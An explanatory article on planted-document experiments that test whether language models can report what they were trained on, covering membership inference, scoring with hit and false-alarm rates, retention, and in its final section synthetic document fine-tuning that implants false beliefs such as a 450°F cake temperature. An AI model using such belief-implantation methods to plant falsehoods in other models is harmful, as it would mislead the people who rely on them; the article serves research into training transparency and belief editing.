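# Fine-tuning on planted documents to test whether language models can report what they were trained on

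## How a planted-document experiment works

A planted-document experiment tests whether a large language model can correctly state what was in its training data. A large language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and it writes by doing this repeatedly. Researchers invent documents that exist nowhere else, add a random half of them to a model's training data, hold back the rest, and then question the model. Because the researchers know which documents they added, they can mark each answer right or wrong.

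Hardly anyone can check a commercial model's answers about its training data. A chatbot asked whether its training data included a certain novel will usually answer, and the answer may be true, but there is no public list to check it against. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of openness, found training data as opaque as in earlier years. The law has changed this only a little. A Californian statute in force since January 2026 asks developers for a "high-level summary" of their datasets, not a list of documents, according to Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect*. The European Union's AI Act also requires a summary, but Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, found in March 2026 that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published one.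 Developers themselves may not know in detail what their datasets contain. The British data protection regulator concluded that many do not sufficiently understand whether their datasets contain personal data, according to National Law Review's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Compliance of Generative AI Foundation Model*.

Membership inference tests use statistics, rather than questions to the model, to detect whether a text was in its training data. They rely on the idea that a training text should be slightly more predictable to the model than a comparable new text. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that such tests cannot settle a dispute about a commercial model. A positive result is convincing only if the test rarely produces false positives. Measuring that rate would require copies of the same model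 trained without the disputed text, which outsiders cannot make. The usual substitute is a set of texts that the model cannot have seen, for instance because they are too recent. But texts gathered afterwards differ from the training texts in date, source, style and length, as Nik Khah (2026) points out in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, and a test can score well by detecting any of those differences. Questioning the model directly has the same problem, because a model that answers "yes" to whatever sounds old and famous would appear to recognize its training data.

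### Pretraining, fine-tuning and adapters

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that determine what it predicts from a given text. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous collection of text and adjusts the weights slightly at each step to make the actual next token more probable. Meta pretrained its open model Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning continues from the pretrained weights with a much smaller and more selective set of texts. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant by training the model to imitate example dialogues. It is also how researchers plant documents, since pretraining a model for every experiment would cost far too much. The weight difference is the change that fine-tuning makes to the weights.

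Full fine-tuning can change every weight, while training an adapter leaves the original weights fixed and changes only a small number of added ones. The usual kind of adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. For a weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA learns two thin matrices, B with 4,096 rows and r columns and A with r rows and 4,096 columns. The model then computes with W + BA instead of W. The number r is the rank. At rank 8, the two thin matrices hold 65,536 numbers in total, about 0.4 percent of the number in W. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, planted hidden topics with adapters of rank 1 and news stories with adapters of rank 8, then trained a further adapter to make the altered model describe what had changed. Adapters appeal to experimenters partly because removing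 one restores the original model, which can then be asked the same questions for comparison.

### The experiment, step by step

Researchers begin by inventing the material so that the model cannot already know it from pretraining. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write short premises for fictional events, expand each into an outline of people and places, and turn the outlines into news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts. A reader can still guess some facts about an invented event, such as that a mayor visited the flooded streets after a flood. The team therefore asked GPT-4o every question twice, with and without the document, and based their multiple-choice tests only on questions it could not answer without the document. Experiments with real texts need a different precaution. For *Hubble*,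 a set of models built to study memorization, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) searched the pretraining collection for copies of the texts they planned to insert and removed 7,540 matching documents.

The experimenters then split the documents at random into two halves. They add one half, the planted documents, to the training data and leave out the other, the withheld documents. Zhang and colleagues describe the ideal case as a thought experiment in which the developer has the text in hand and flips a fair coin to decide whether to leave it in the training set. A planted-document experiment carries out this random assignment in practice. Because chance alone decides which half a document lands in, the halves have no systematic difference in style, date or difficulty for a model to exploit. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, matched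 the halves more closely by pairing documents of similar source, length and difficulty and randomizing within each pair. Research papers that they never inserted also became more predictable to the model, apparently because related papers had gone in. A withheld half lets researchers detect this kind of drift.

It matters whether researchers withhold whole events or individual documents. Kirchenbauer and colleagues made one version of their dataset that left some events out of the training data entirely, and another that covered every event but left out some of the documents about it. In the second version, the model has not trained on the text of a withheld article, but most of the information in it is already in the training data.

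The next step is to fine-tune the model on the planted half. Kirchenbauer and colleagues mixed the invented documents into ordinary web text at a rate of 5 percent. At 50 or 100 percent, the models seemed to go straight to reciting the documents without first learning anything more general. The researchers also ran the same training on the web text alone, which shows whether further training by itself would have changed the answers.

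Before asking the model for a report, the researchers check retention, meaning a measurable lasting effect of the trained text on the model's outputs or probabilities. They can do this by giving the model the beginning of a planted document and seeing whether it continues the text word for word. *FictionalQA* used the last 50 tokens as the target. The models reproduced almost none of these endings before training, and almost none from withheld documents at any point, while the rate for planted documents rose with repetition. Researchers need this check because exposure, the bare fact that a text went through training, may leave little trace. A model that answers "no" when asked about a planted document has failed at reporting only if it retained the document, as it has when it can recite it. If it retained nothing, the failure is one of memory and doesn't bear on whether models can describe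 their own training.

The researchers then ask the model for a training report, a statement about what was in its training data. They ask in a fresh conversation so that the answer cannot come from earlier turns. A yes/no question has to present or describe the document, so the model can judge by how the text reads. The comparison is still valid as long as the withheld documents read the same way.

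Finally, the researchers score the answers, counting each "yes" to a withheld document as a false report. Without this count, a model that answers "yes" to everything would seem to have perfect knowledge of its training. Research on whether models can detect tampering with their own internal states uses the same kind of check. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) describes an experiment by Lindsey, who inserted a concept into a model's internal activity and asked whether anything unusual had happened. The model sometimes noticed. This is some evidence of detection because there were no false positives in a hundred trials with nothing inserted.

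### Four meanings of "training contents"

Suppose that one of the planted documents reads as follows:

> The lighthouse at Tarn Skerry stands eleven fathoms tall. Ilse Maddern, its last keeper, wired it for electricity in 1931 with a cable she laid herself along two hundred fathoms of seabed from the village.

"What was in the training data" can mean at least four things here, and a model may report one correctly while failing on the others.

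The narrowest thing a model can retain from a document is its exact text. To test retention, researchers give the model the first sentence of a passage and check whether it produces the second. To test reporting, they ask, "Did your training data contain this passage?" and check whether the answer is correct. The right comparison is a paraphrase of the passage. Wei and colleagues built this comparison into *Hubble* by taking pairs of differently worded sentences with the same meaning and randomly choosing one from each pair to insert in the training data. However, *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) showed that a model can complete a passage word for word even when that exact sequence was not in its training data, presumably because the data contained near-copies and overlapping pieces.

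A model may also learn a document's claims without learning its wording. It may answer "Ilse Maddern" when asked who brought electricity to Tarn Skerry, yet be unable to reproduce any sentence of the document. Kirchenbauer and colleagues call this factual memorization, as distinct from verbatim memorization, and found that the two can arise under different conditions. A test for factual memorization would use the same notice with a different keeper's name as the comparison document.

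Asking for the topic is an even looser test, because a model could correctly answer "lighthouses" or, more vaguely, "maritime history" without having kept Maddern's name. Goel and colleagues built a test that asks for something between a topic and a claim. They wrote a headline (one was about a dragon boat race in Vancouver), spread its content across 100 generated news stories that never stated it, fine-tuned a model on the stories and asked for the headline. The model had no sentence to copy, so it had to summarize the stories to answer correctly.

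The notice also gives every length in fathoms, with no comment on the choice of unit. One document would be unlikely to teach the model to do the same, but after several hundred of the same kind, it might start to answer that the Eiffel Tower is about 180 fathoms tall. Answering in fathoms is the behavior, and a statement such as "I tend to give lengths in fathoms" is a report of the behavior. The training text contains no such statement. The comparison model would be trained on the same notices with lengths in meters.

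These four can overlap. In *FictionalQA*, training on the documents raised the models' multiple-choice scores on questions about the planted events, but it raised their scores on questions about withheld events almost as much. The models had evidently learned general patterns in the invented material, such as its style and the kinds of names and outcomes GPT-4o tends to invent, along with the facts. A researcher who compared scores only before and after training would have credited the whole gain to knowledge of particular events. The small gap between the planted and withheld halves is a safer measure of that knowledge.

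The experimenter must therefore make clear whether the question is about the passage's exact text or its claims. If the model was trained only on a paraphrase of the Tarn Skerry notice, the answer "yes, I was trained on that passage" is false about the text but fair about the claims.

### Scoring yes/no answers

Researchers might fine-tune two models on 100 planted documents each and withhold another 100. They then ask each model whether each of the 200 documents was in its training data. Model A answers "yes" for 80 of the planted documents and 60 of the withheld ones. Model B answers "yes" for 40 planted documents and 5 withheld ones.

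The hit rate, H, is the share of planted documents that get a "yes", and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of withheld documents that get one.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate H | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| False-alarm rate F | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Difference H − F | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Accuracy over all 200 | 0.60 | 0.675 |
| Sensitivity index d′ | 0.59 | 1.39 |

A's hit rate is twice B's, but every other row favors B. Accuracy counts correct answers of both kinds, which gives (80 + 40)/200 for A and (40 + 95)/200 for B. When the two halves are equal in size, accuracy always equals 0.5 plus half of H − F, so it adds no information beyond the row above it.

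The last row comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use for experiments on recognition memory. A participant studies a list of words, then sees old and new words mixed together and says which are old. The theory assumes that every item evokes some amount of familiarity, that old items evoke more on average, and that the participant answers "yes" whenever the familiarity exceeds a cutoff, the criterion c. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) writes the standard version out. Familiarity follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on d′/2 for old items and on −d′/2 for new ones, so that

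P(yes | old) = Φ(d′/2 − c) and P(yes | new) = Φ(−d′/2 − c),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Put planted for old and withheld for new, and the two probabilities are H and F. Writing z for the inverse of Φ and subtracting one equation from the other gives d′ = z(H) − z(F). Adding them gives c = −½(z(H) + z(F)). For A, d′ is 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59. For B it is −0.25 − (−1.64) = 1.39. The criteria are about −0.55 and 0.95, which is to say that A answers "yes" readily and B does so reluctantly. None of this requires that a language model literally has a feeling of familiarity. It is a way of keeping the ability to tell the halves apart separate from the willingness to answer "yes".

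B's larger separation shows that it is the better reporter. It recognizes fewer planted documents than A in the actual test, 40 compared with 80, only because its cutoff for answering "yes" is higher. If A's cutoff were raised until it gave a false "yes" to only 5 of the withheld documents, as B does, then with its d′ of 0.59 it would recognize about 15 of the planted ones, compared with B's 40. If B's cutoff were lowered until it gave 60 false "yes" answers, as A does, it would recognize about 95 of the planted documents, compared with A's 80.

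The difference also shows in how often a "yes" is right. A gave 140 "yes" answers, of which 80 were right (57 percent), barely better than a coin toss. B gave 45, of which 40 were right (89 percent). In real life, far fewer than half of the texts people ask about may have been used in training. If the proportion were one in a hundred, a "yes" from A would be right about 1.3 percent of the time and one from B about 7.5 percent, so even B's would mostly be wrong. A "no" from B is weak evidence in either case, since 60 of its 155 were about planted documents, and a rights holder could not rely on B for a complete list of the works used.

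The two quantities are easy to confuse. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models know when to call an outside tool. Gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool and Phi-3.5-mini called it most of the time, yet their accuracy was nearly the same, at 0.65 and 0.64 (averaged over the two kinds of case). Further training could also shift a model's criterion with no significant change in its sensitivity. A rise in "yes" answers after an intervention is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned more.

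A model with a very strict criterion for answering "yes" can appear to lack an ability it has. In pilot work reported in *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked four commercial models whether short German chat messages came from a person or an AI. Claude Opus 4.6 labeled at most 16 percent of the AI messages as AI, but its confidence ratings ranked a random AI message above a random human one in 69 to 90 percent of comparisons, depending on the prompt. Researchers can recover this kind of information by asking for a degree of confidence along with the "yes" or "no".

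If a model makes no false alarms, z(F) is infinite, so d′ needs a correction. The usual one, used in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of judgments about who is human, adds half a "yes" to each count and one to each total. With 100 documents in each half, 40 hits and no false alarms then give a d′ of about 2.3, but this figure depends heavily on the correction. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that when every model's hit rate is close to 1, differences in d′ reflect only the false alarms. Sampling error also matters. With 100 documents in each half, the standard error is about 0.2 for either model in the example, so a gap of 0.8 is probably meaningful and a gap of 0.2 is not. It seems best to publish both raw rates next to any index. Where a false accusation would do serious harm, the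 most useful single figure may be the hit rate at a very low false-alarm rate, which Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, recommended in place of average accuracy.

### Scoring open answers

The open question "What were you trained on?" is harder than a yes/no question, and its answers can't be scored directly as hits and false alarms. A yes/no question names the candidate, so the model only has to recognize it. A model could do that and still fail to describe its training documents when asked the open question, much as people can recognize a face without recalling the name. The open question also has no fixed set of possible answers, so there is no obvious chance level, and answers can be partly right. For a model fine-tuned on the Tarn Skerry notices, "lighthouse keepers" is a very good answer, "history" is a weak one, and "a wide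 range of text from the internet" is useless because it is true of nearly every model.

The common solution is to grade how close the model's answer is to the truth. Goel and colleagues asked each model "What topic were you trained on?" and had another language model compare the answer with the true topic on a five-point scale. This grade needs a baseline, because some answers are likely regardless of the training. In one task, *Connecting the Dots* (2024) asked a fine-tuned model to name a real city that its training data had described only indirectly. Because models favor certain cities anyway, the paper also measured how probable the correct city was under random prompts of the same kind.

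A similar baseline works for training reports when there are many fine-tuned models, each with its own topic. The researchers grade every answer against the model's own topic and against the other models' topics. If the average scores are 3.4 and 3.1 respectively, nearly all of the apparent success comes from answers vague enough to fit any topic, and only the 0.3-point difference could reflect the model's own training.

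A model that lists fifty topics will probably include the right one, so long answers also need to be scored on how many of the listed topics are correct. Suppose the planted documents covered ten topics and the model names eight, six of them correctly. It has found 60 percent of the planted topics, and 75 percent of the topics it named are correct. The other two are false reports. The result should include both percentages, because a longer list can raise the first while lowering the second.

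## Being trained on a document and retaining it

Researchers who plant a document in a model's training data know that the model was exposed to it. To establish retention, they have to show that the model's outputs or probabilities differ measurably from what they would have been if the researchers had left that document out and changed nothing else.

A model cannot report a document that left no trace in it. Suppose two copies of a model differ only in that one was trained on the Tarn Skerry notice, and both give the same probabilities to every continuation of every prompt. When asked whether the notice was in their training data, they will answer "yes" equally often, and any given answer will be right for one copy and wrong for the other. More honesty or better self-knowledge would not help, because nothing in either copy depends on the notice.

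This excuse holds only if the two copies do not differ at all. Researchers can't show that, because they can never try every prompt. They can only show that a particular measure found no difference. A model that fails to recite the notice may still give its wording a slightly higher probability than the other copy does.

Models also see some texts more often than others during training. Nik Khah treats the number of copies of a text in the training data as a dose. Anyone can look up this number for two open model families, OLMo 2 and Pythia, because a public index counts how often any phrase occurs in their pretraining data. In a planted-document experiment, the researchers choose the number of copies themselves.

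### One exposure in an official training run

Banaei and colleagues made the most careful measurement of a small dose of planted documents, using OLMo 2 1B, an open model with one billion weights from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2). AI2 trained it on 4 trillion tokens, then on 50 billion more in a stage called mid-training. During this stage, the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, falls steadily to zero. AI2 had published the model from just before mid-training, the data, and the random seed that fixes the order of the data, so the team could rerun the whole stage with the same text in the same order, replacing only 0.2 percent of the chunks with their own documents. They used AI2's released model, trained on the original chunks, as the counterfactual, meaning the model as it would have been without the planted documents.

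The team flipped a coin to choose which document to plant from each of 7,814 matched pairs. Nearly all the documents were real research papers, Wikipedia pages and Stack Exchange posts. To make sure the model had not already trained on them, the team searched 8.3 tebibytes of AI2's training data for shared passages of 40 words or more and replaced 156 candidates. The main results cover the 4,832 pairs that passed this check and whose planted document was planted exactly once.

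For each document d, the team computed a gain,

τ(d) = L_with(d) − L_without(d),

where L is the average log-probability per token that the model trained with the planted documents, or the one trained without them, gives to the text. They then subtracted the gain of the withheld partner from the gain of the planted document and averaged over all pairs. The result was 0.0221 nats per token (a nat is the unit of the natural logarithm), so one exposure made each token about 2.2 percent more probable on average. The planted document gained more than its partner in 85 percent of pairs, and with thousands of pairs there is no real doubt that the effect exists.

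The signal is much too weak to identify one document. The differences within pairs had a standard deviation of 0.0309, which is larger than their mean. A threshold that flagged 1 percent of the withheld documents caught only 3.8 percent of the planted ones. A random planted document had a higher gain than a random withheld one 76.7 percent of the time, which under the bell-curve model of recognition corresponds to a d′ of about 1.03 and a hit rate of almost 10 percent at the same false-alarm rate. The actual hit rate was lower because some withheld documents, mostly research papers, also had large gains, which pushed the threshold up. With a separate threshold for each kind of document, the hit rate was 52 percent for Stack Exchange posts, which are short and often formulaic, and 5.5 percent for full research papers.

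Even these figures depend on having the second model for comparison. With the trained model alone, average log-probability ranked a planted document above a withheld one 51.9 percent of the time, and the best measure did so 56.6 percent of the time. A model answering a question about its own training is in a similar position, since it has no copy of itself trained without the document. It might do better than these measures if its internal activity holds information that its output probabilities don't show, but Banaei and colleagues did not test methods that read internal activity. Still, if a model processed a document once among billions of tokens and then denies having been trained on it, that is little evidence that the model is bad at reporting.

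### What thirteen pairs can show

Weak evidence about single documents adds up over a collection. Dividing the mean difference by its standard deviation gives a standardized effect of 0.71. Suppose that researchers want a test that reports an effect by mistake at most one time in twenty and detects a real one four times in five. The number of pairs they need is approximately

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) / 0.71)² ≈ 12.3,

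where 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the bell curve that correspond to those two error rates. Rounded up, that is 13 pairs, and when the team repeatedly drew 13 pairs from their data, the test succeeded in 81 percent of draws.

The figure depends on a close comparison model and well-matched withheld documents. Fourteen pairs are enough when the comparison model was trained with the same recipe in a different data order, but 87 are needed when it is the model from before mid-training, which is all most outsiders would have. Poor matching is a bigger problem, and a larger collection doesn't fix it. Related papers caused a drift of 0.0421 nats per token in withheld ones, nearly twice the further 0.0232 that planting a paper added. When the team compared 13 unplanted papers with Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9 percent of trials.

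Yes/no answers from a model can likewise contain a weak signal that is detectable only over many documents. If a model answered "yes" to 7 percent of planted documents and 5 percent of withheld ones, researchers would need about 1,700 documents in each half to detect the gap with the same error rates. The gap would show that training had some effect on the answers, but a single "yes" would be almost no evidence that the model was trained on that document. The gap also wouldn't show that the model could answer a question about the whole collection, such as whether its training data included papers from a certain journal. In the 13-pair test, the researchers add up the results outside the model.

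### Repetition, forgetting and later training

A document leaves a stronger trace in a model when it is repeated in the training data. Banaei and colleagues planted some research papers up to 32 times and found that the effect grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies.

| Copies of each paper | Average effect (nats per token) | Planted papers caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
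| 1 | 0.023 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.040 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.080 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.159 | 79% |

The last column is approximate because there are only about 100 pairs for each number of copies, so one or two withheld papers determine the threshold. But a model trained on one copy of a planted document is clearly in a very different state from a model trained on eight.

Much of the effect of a single exposure fades as training goes on. The team measured this by saving the model every 1,000 updates, 24 times in all. Documents introduced in the first 4,000 updates had an average effect of 0.084 soon afterwards, and 21 percent of it remained at the end. Documents introduced after update 20,000 had an initial effect of only 0.022, because the learning rate was by then close to zero, but 82 percent of it remained. Both groups therefore ended at about 0.018, and someone who tested only the finished model might conclude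 that nothing had been forgotten. The final effects match by coincidence under this learning-rate schedule, so researchers who plant documents at different points in training can't rely on getting the same result.

Developers then turn a pretrained model into an assistant through post-training, which for OLMo 2 consists of imitating example dialogues, learning from preferences between pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The team put both of their models through AI2's full recipe. The effect dropped to 70 percent of its earlier size after the dialogues, recovered to 90 percent after the preference stage, and was 89 percent at the point corresponding to AI2's released chat model. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to question a chat model about its pretraining. However, the documents that showed the effect most strongly were often different after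 post-training (the correlation between the two sets of pair differences was 0.32). A retention check done before post-training is therefore a poor guide to which documents the chat model has retained, and researchers need to run the check on the model they will question.

Tests of retention should also show the model the text in the form it was trained on. The team planted some papers as LaTeX source, the markup many scientists write in. The effect was about a third as large when measured on text extracted from the PDFs of the same papers as on the source itself, with a wide margin of error. A yes/no question that presents a cleaned-up copy of a planted document may therefore miss much of what the model has retained.

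A model's reports about its training are easier to interpret if researchers score the documents it retained separately. Suppose a model can recite the endings of 30 out of 100 planted documents. When asked whether it was trained on each document, it answers "yes" to 24 of those 30, to 4 of the other 70, and to 5 of 100 withheld documents. Its overall hit rate is only 28 percent, but it recognized 80 percent of the documents it could recite. Its 6 percent hit rate on the rest is about the same as its 5 percent false-alarm rate, so nearly all of its misses are documents it did not retain. However, the documents it can recite may be unusually formulaic, and it may answer "yes" to formulaic text whether or not it was trained on it. If each planted document has a matched withheld partner, researchers can account for this by measuring the false-alarm rate on the partners of those 30 documents.

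All of these measurements come from one small model and one stage of training, and the team planned only the basic comparison of log-probabilities in advance. Larger models may well retain more from one exposure. Fine-tuning also usually exposes models to planted documents much more. Planted text made up about one token in 740 of the OLMo 2 run, and most of the documents appeared once. In *FictionalQA*, one training sample in twenty was an invented document, and the model was trained on the collection repeatedly.

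### Reciting invented documents and answering questions about them

Kirchenbauer and colleagues built their dataset from 100 invented events. They had GPT-4o write each premise from a year and a few random words, so that the events would differ, and told it to avoid science-fiction staples such as time travel. GPT-4o then wrote 15 documents about each event and five questions about each document. The team removed duplicate and guessable questions, which left 3,036 of the original 7,500.

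The team fine-tuned Llama and Gemma models on the documents without the questions and tracked two kinds of retention. Early in training, the planted and the withheld documents both became more predictable, so the models were learning something that the two halves shared. Later, the planted documents continued to become more predictable while the withheld ones became less so, which is the usual sign that a model has begun to memorize particular texts. Scores on the multiple-choice questions rose during the early period, in fewer than five passes through the documents and well before the strongest models could recite all the endings.

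The models were also trained on the outlines from which GPT-4o had written the documents. They soon predicted these plain lists almost perfectly, but their scores on the questions improved less than with any other version of the data. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suspect that varied wording helps a model learn a fact in a form it can use. The result doesn't isolate the effect of wording, because there were far fewer outlines than documents and the models trained on each one many more times.

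A single retention check could therefore mislead in either case. If researchers tested only recitation, they would conclude that a model in the early period had retained little, although it already did better on the questions. If they used only the questions, they would underrate a model that had nearly memorized the outlines. It seems best to match the check to what the model is asked to report, using a recitation test for a passage and a test of facts for an event.

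The tests of facts have a different problem, which is that the model improved almost as much on questions about the withheld events as on questions about the planted ones. Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, rose from 31.9 to 45.3 percent on the planted events (13.4 points) and from 30.5 to 43.4 percent on the withheld ones (12.9 points). The final gap of 1.9 points is about one standard error if the questions are treated as independent, and the true standard error is probably larger because questions about the same event are related. The gain did come from the invented documents, since training on ordinary web text alone left scores flat, but this test gives almost no evidence that the model learned what happened in particular events.

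The model may have learned more than the test could detect. The wrong options were answers to other questions, chosen by a smaller model for grammatical fit, and many were absurd. "Western and Eastern" appeared as an option in almost a third of the questions. Among the questions the model newly got right, it had previously chosen "Western and Eastern" on about a quarter of those about planted events and three in ten of those about withheld events. Learning to reject an absurd option raises scores on planted and withheld events equally, which can hide a real difference in knowledge. The team has since generated a second set of multiple-choice questions to avoid these flaws, but the published results use the first.

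A model could answer questions about its training in the same way, by recognizing the genre. After training on documents about 66 invented events, it might answer "yes" when asked whether it was trained on a document about a sixty-seventh, because the document reads like GPT-4o's inventions. That inference would be reasonable and based on something the model did learn in training, but the report about that document would still be false.

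### Reciting a text that was not in the data

Reciting a long, unusual passage word for word seems to be much more reliable evidence that a model was trained on it, since the model is very unlikely to produce it by chance. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* describes two experiments that test this inference, one by deleting texts from the training data and one by adding altered copies.

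For the deletion experiment, the researchers pretrained models of up to 2.8 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They prompted the models with the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded whether they produced the next 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion weights did so for 151,598 of these 50-token texts. The researchers then deleted every exact copy of those texts from the data and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed about 40 percent of them.

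The new model could complete some deleted texts because it had trained on many similar pages. One of these texts came from a genealogy site that prints the same sentences for every surname, changing only the name. Others were standard citations of a study-guide website. The researchers checked a random sample of such texts and found near-copies of every one still in the data.

They counted a text as a member of the training data if it shared at least one n-gram, a run of n consecutive tokens, with any training document. Developers commonly use similar definitions to remove duplicates and to check whether test questions have leaked into the training data. If n equals the full length of the text, only exact copies count, so the genealogy page is a non-member even though the model can recite it. A smaller n catches more near-copies. With n set to 5, the new model completed only about 1 percent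 of the deleted texts, mostly predictable sequences such as counting in Roman numerals, but the filter had removed about 31 percent of all the training data. When so much of the web overlaps with the deleted texts, the definition is no use for deciding whether a model trained on a particular document.

In the second experiment, the researchers deliberately made models recite texts. They took recent passages of about 1,000 characters, such as part of a newspaper article on the sprinter Noah Lyles, and fine-tuned models on up to 2,000 corrupted versions of each. One method replaced tokens at intervals with random ones. Another flipped letters between upper and lower case, so that a sentence might begin "tHe LiGHthOUse aT taRN SKerRy". This keeps the wording the same for a human reader but changes almost all the tokens the model receives. Even a model with half a billion weights could recite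 its passage after training on versions with half of the tokens replaced. Training on short pieces of the text surrounded by random tokens mostly failed to make models recite it. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones.

No choice of n solves this, and the paper argues that a different measure of similarity would not fix the underlying problem either. Defining membership by overlap compares only the finished texts, but the corrupted versions carry information about the original because somebody made them from it. *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?* (Liu, 2025), by the paper's first author, presents an earlier draft in which membership also covers a text's near neighbors in the data, its origin and its preprocessing. The draft still treats recitation as strong evidence that the content was in the training data. That seems right for the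 natural cases, where near-copies or simple patterns explained the completions. The experiments mainly discredit the claim that recitation shows a model trained on one exact sequence of tokens.

### A definition for planted documents

One fix is to count near-copies as members. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) defines a text as a member if the training data contains a sequence of the same length within a chosen distance of it. A text with a near-copy in the training data therefore cannot be used as an example of unseen text. This rule handles the study-guide citations, but it would not normally cover a paraphrase or a news story that tells the same events in other words.

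Researchers who plant documents can do better, because they know where each text came from. They can count a document as planted if they put it, or any text made from it, into the training data. They can count it as withheld only if they put in neither and a search of the rest of the data finds no near-copy. They then need to compare texts for similarity only to catch copies that got in by accident. They should flip the coin once for a whole family of documents, such as the 15 about one invented event, and plant or withhold them together, since they all come from the same premise.

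This definition is too loose for a question about exact wording. If researchers plant 14 documents about Tarn Skerry and withhold a fifteenth, a model that claims it was trained on a paragraph from the fifteenth has made a false report, but a much less serious one than claiming a document about an event entirely absent from the training data. Researchers should therefore count false reports about withheld sibling documents separately, and calculate the main false-alarm rate from document families they withheld entirely.

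The deletion experiment also affects the retention check. If a model trained without a document completes it just as well, as many would with "Part I, Part II, Part III", the completion is not evidence that a model retained the document. Researchers can run the same prompts on the model before fine-tuning and disregard whatever it already completes. This is easy with invented documents, because the model completes almost none of them before fine-tuning.

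Searching for near-copies is harder. Banaei and colleagues could search all of OLMo 2's training data because AI2 publishes it, but most experimenters fine-tune models whose pretraining data is secret. If that data contains a near-copy of a withheld document, a model that answers "yes" about the document is correct, but its answer will be scored as a false report. Experimenters who use real texts with such models can't rule this out. Texts invented after the model's release avoid the problem, except for the stock phrases and common facts that appear in any invented text.

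## Believing a planted fact and knowing that it was planted

A model can treat a claim as true without being able to say that it learned the claim from its training documents. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on documents that gave 450°F as the normal oven temperature for cakes, when the usual figure is 350°F. In one test, the model mentioned in its reasoning that 350°F was common advice but still settled on 450°F. It had accepted the claim about cakes, but that it was trained on documents making this claim is a separate fact, which documents about ovens do not state.

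Training on those documents makes "450" more probable after text about baking cakes, which is enough for the model to answer questions about baking. To report its training, the model would also need a trace connecting the figure to documents it was trained on, or some way to infer that connection. Similarly, most people who know that Canberra is the capital of Australia can't say where they learned it. People can also remember what a source said without believing it, as readers of novels do.

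A planted fact is a claim, usually false, that researchers train a model to treat as true. A model "believes" it if the model answers and acts as if it were true, whether or not the model has any feeling of conviction.

### Synthetic document fine-tuning

Synthetic document fine-tuning implants a fact by training a model on many generated documents that all take it for granted. Slocum and colleagues adapted the method from earlier work at Anthropic. They begin with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the fact holds. The description supplies background, reasons and consequences, because a false claim usually conflicts with other things the model has learned. If gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square, for instance, the description would have to settle whether a year on Earth still lasted as long, so that the documents didn't contradict one another.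 To support the claim that financial traders unconsciously favor prices at Fibonacci ratios, the description included an invented researcher, a study of 14 million trades and a Swiss hedge fund that profited from the discovery.

A language model then lists kinds of document that might mention the fact, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. It proposes specific documents of each kind, writes them, and criticizes and revises each one. One round of revision strengthened the resulting belief, but a second did not help. Revisions worked best when they made the documents agree with the description and state the claim directly. Making the documents more realistic mattered much less, and it made no difference whether the people and institutions in them were famous, invented or absent.

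For each fact, the team generated 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens for roughly $80. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained a rank-64 adapter on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, Meta's chat model with 70 billion weights, usually with one fact per model. Each invented document began with a short tag that the training did not teach the model to produce. The model therefore learned to write about the fact after seeing the tag, which made it less likely to raise the subject in ordinary conversation.

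The last step is to test the model. Belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and the least plausible facts needed the most. A model trained only on paraphrases of the description did about as well on direct questions as one trained on varied documents, but much worse on questions that involved the fact indirectly.

### Measuring the depth of belief

Slocum and colleagues compared this method with two that need less compute, prompting and mechanistic editing. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions that a model receives before the conversation), and the team used the most effective one. They did the mechanistic editing with AlphaEdit, which directly changes selected weights so that the model links a subject such as "the best temperature for baking cakes" to a new answer. They tested 24 false facts of four kinds.

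| Kind of fact | Example | Could a strict internal test tell it from true statements after fine-tuning? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No, for every fact |
| Event before the knowledge cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | No, for 3 facts of 5 |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Yes |
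| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

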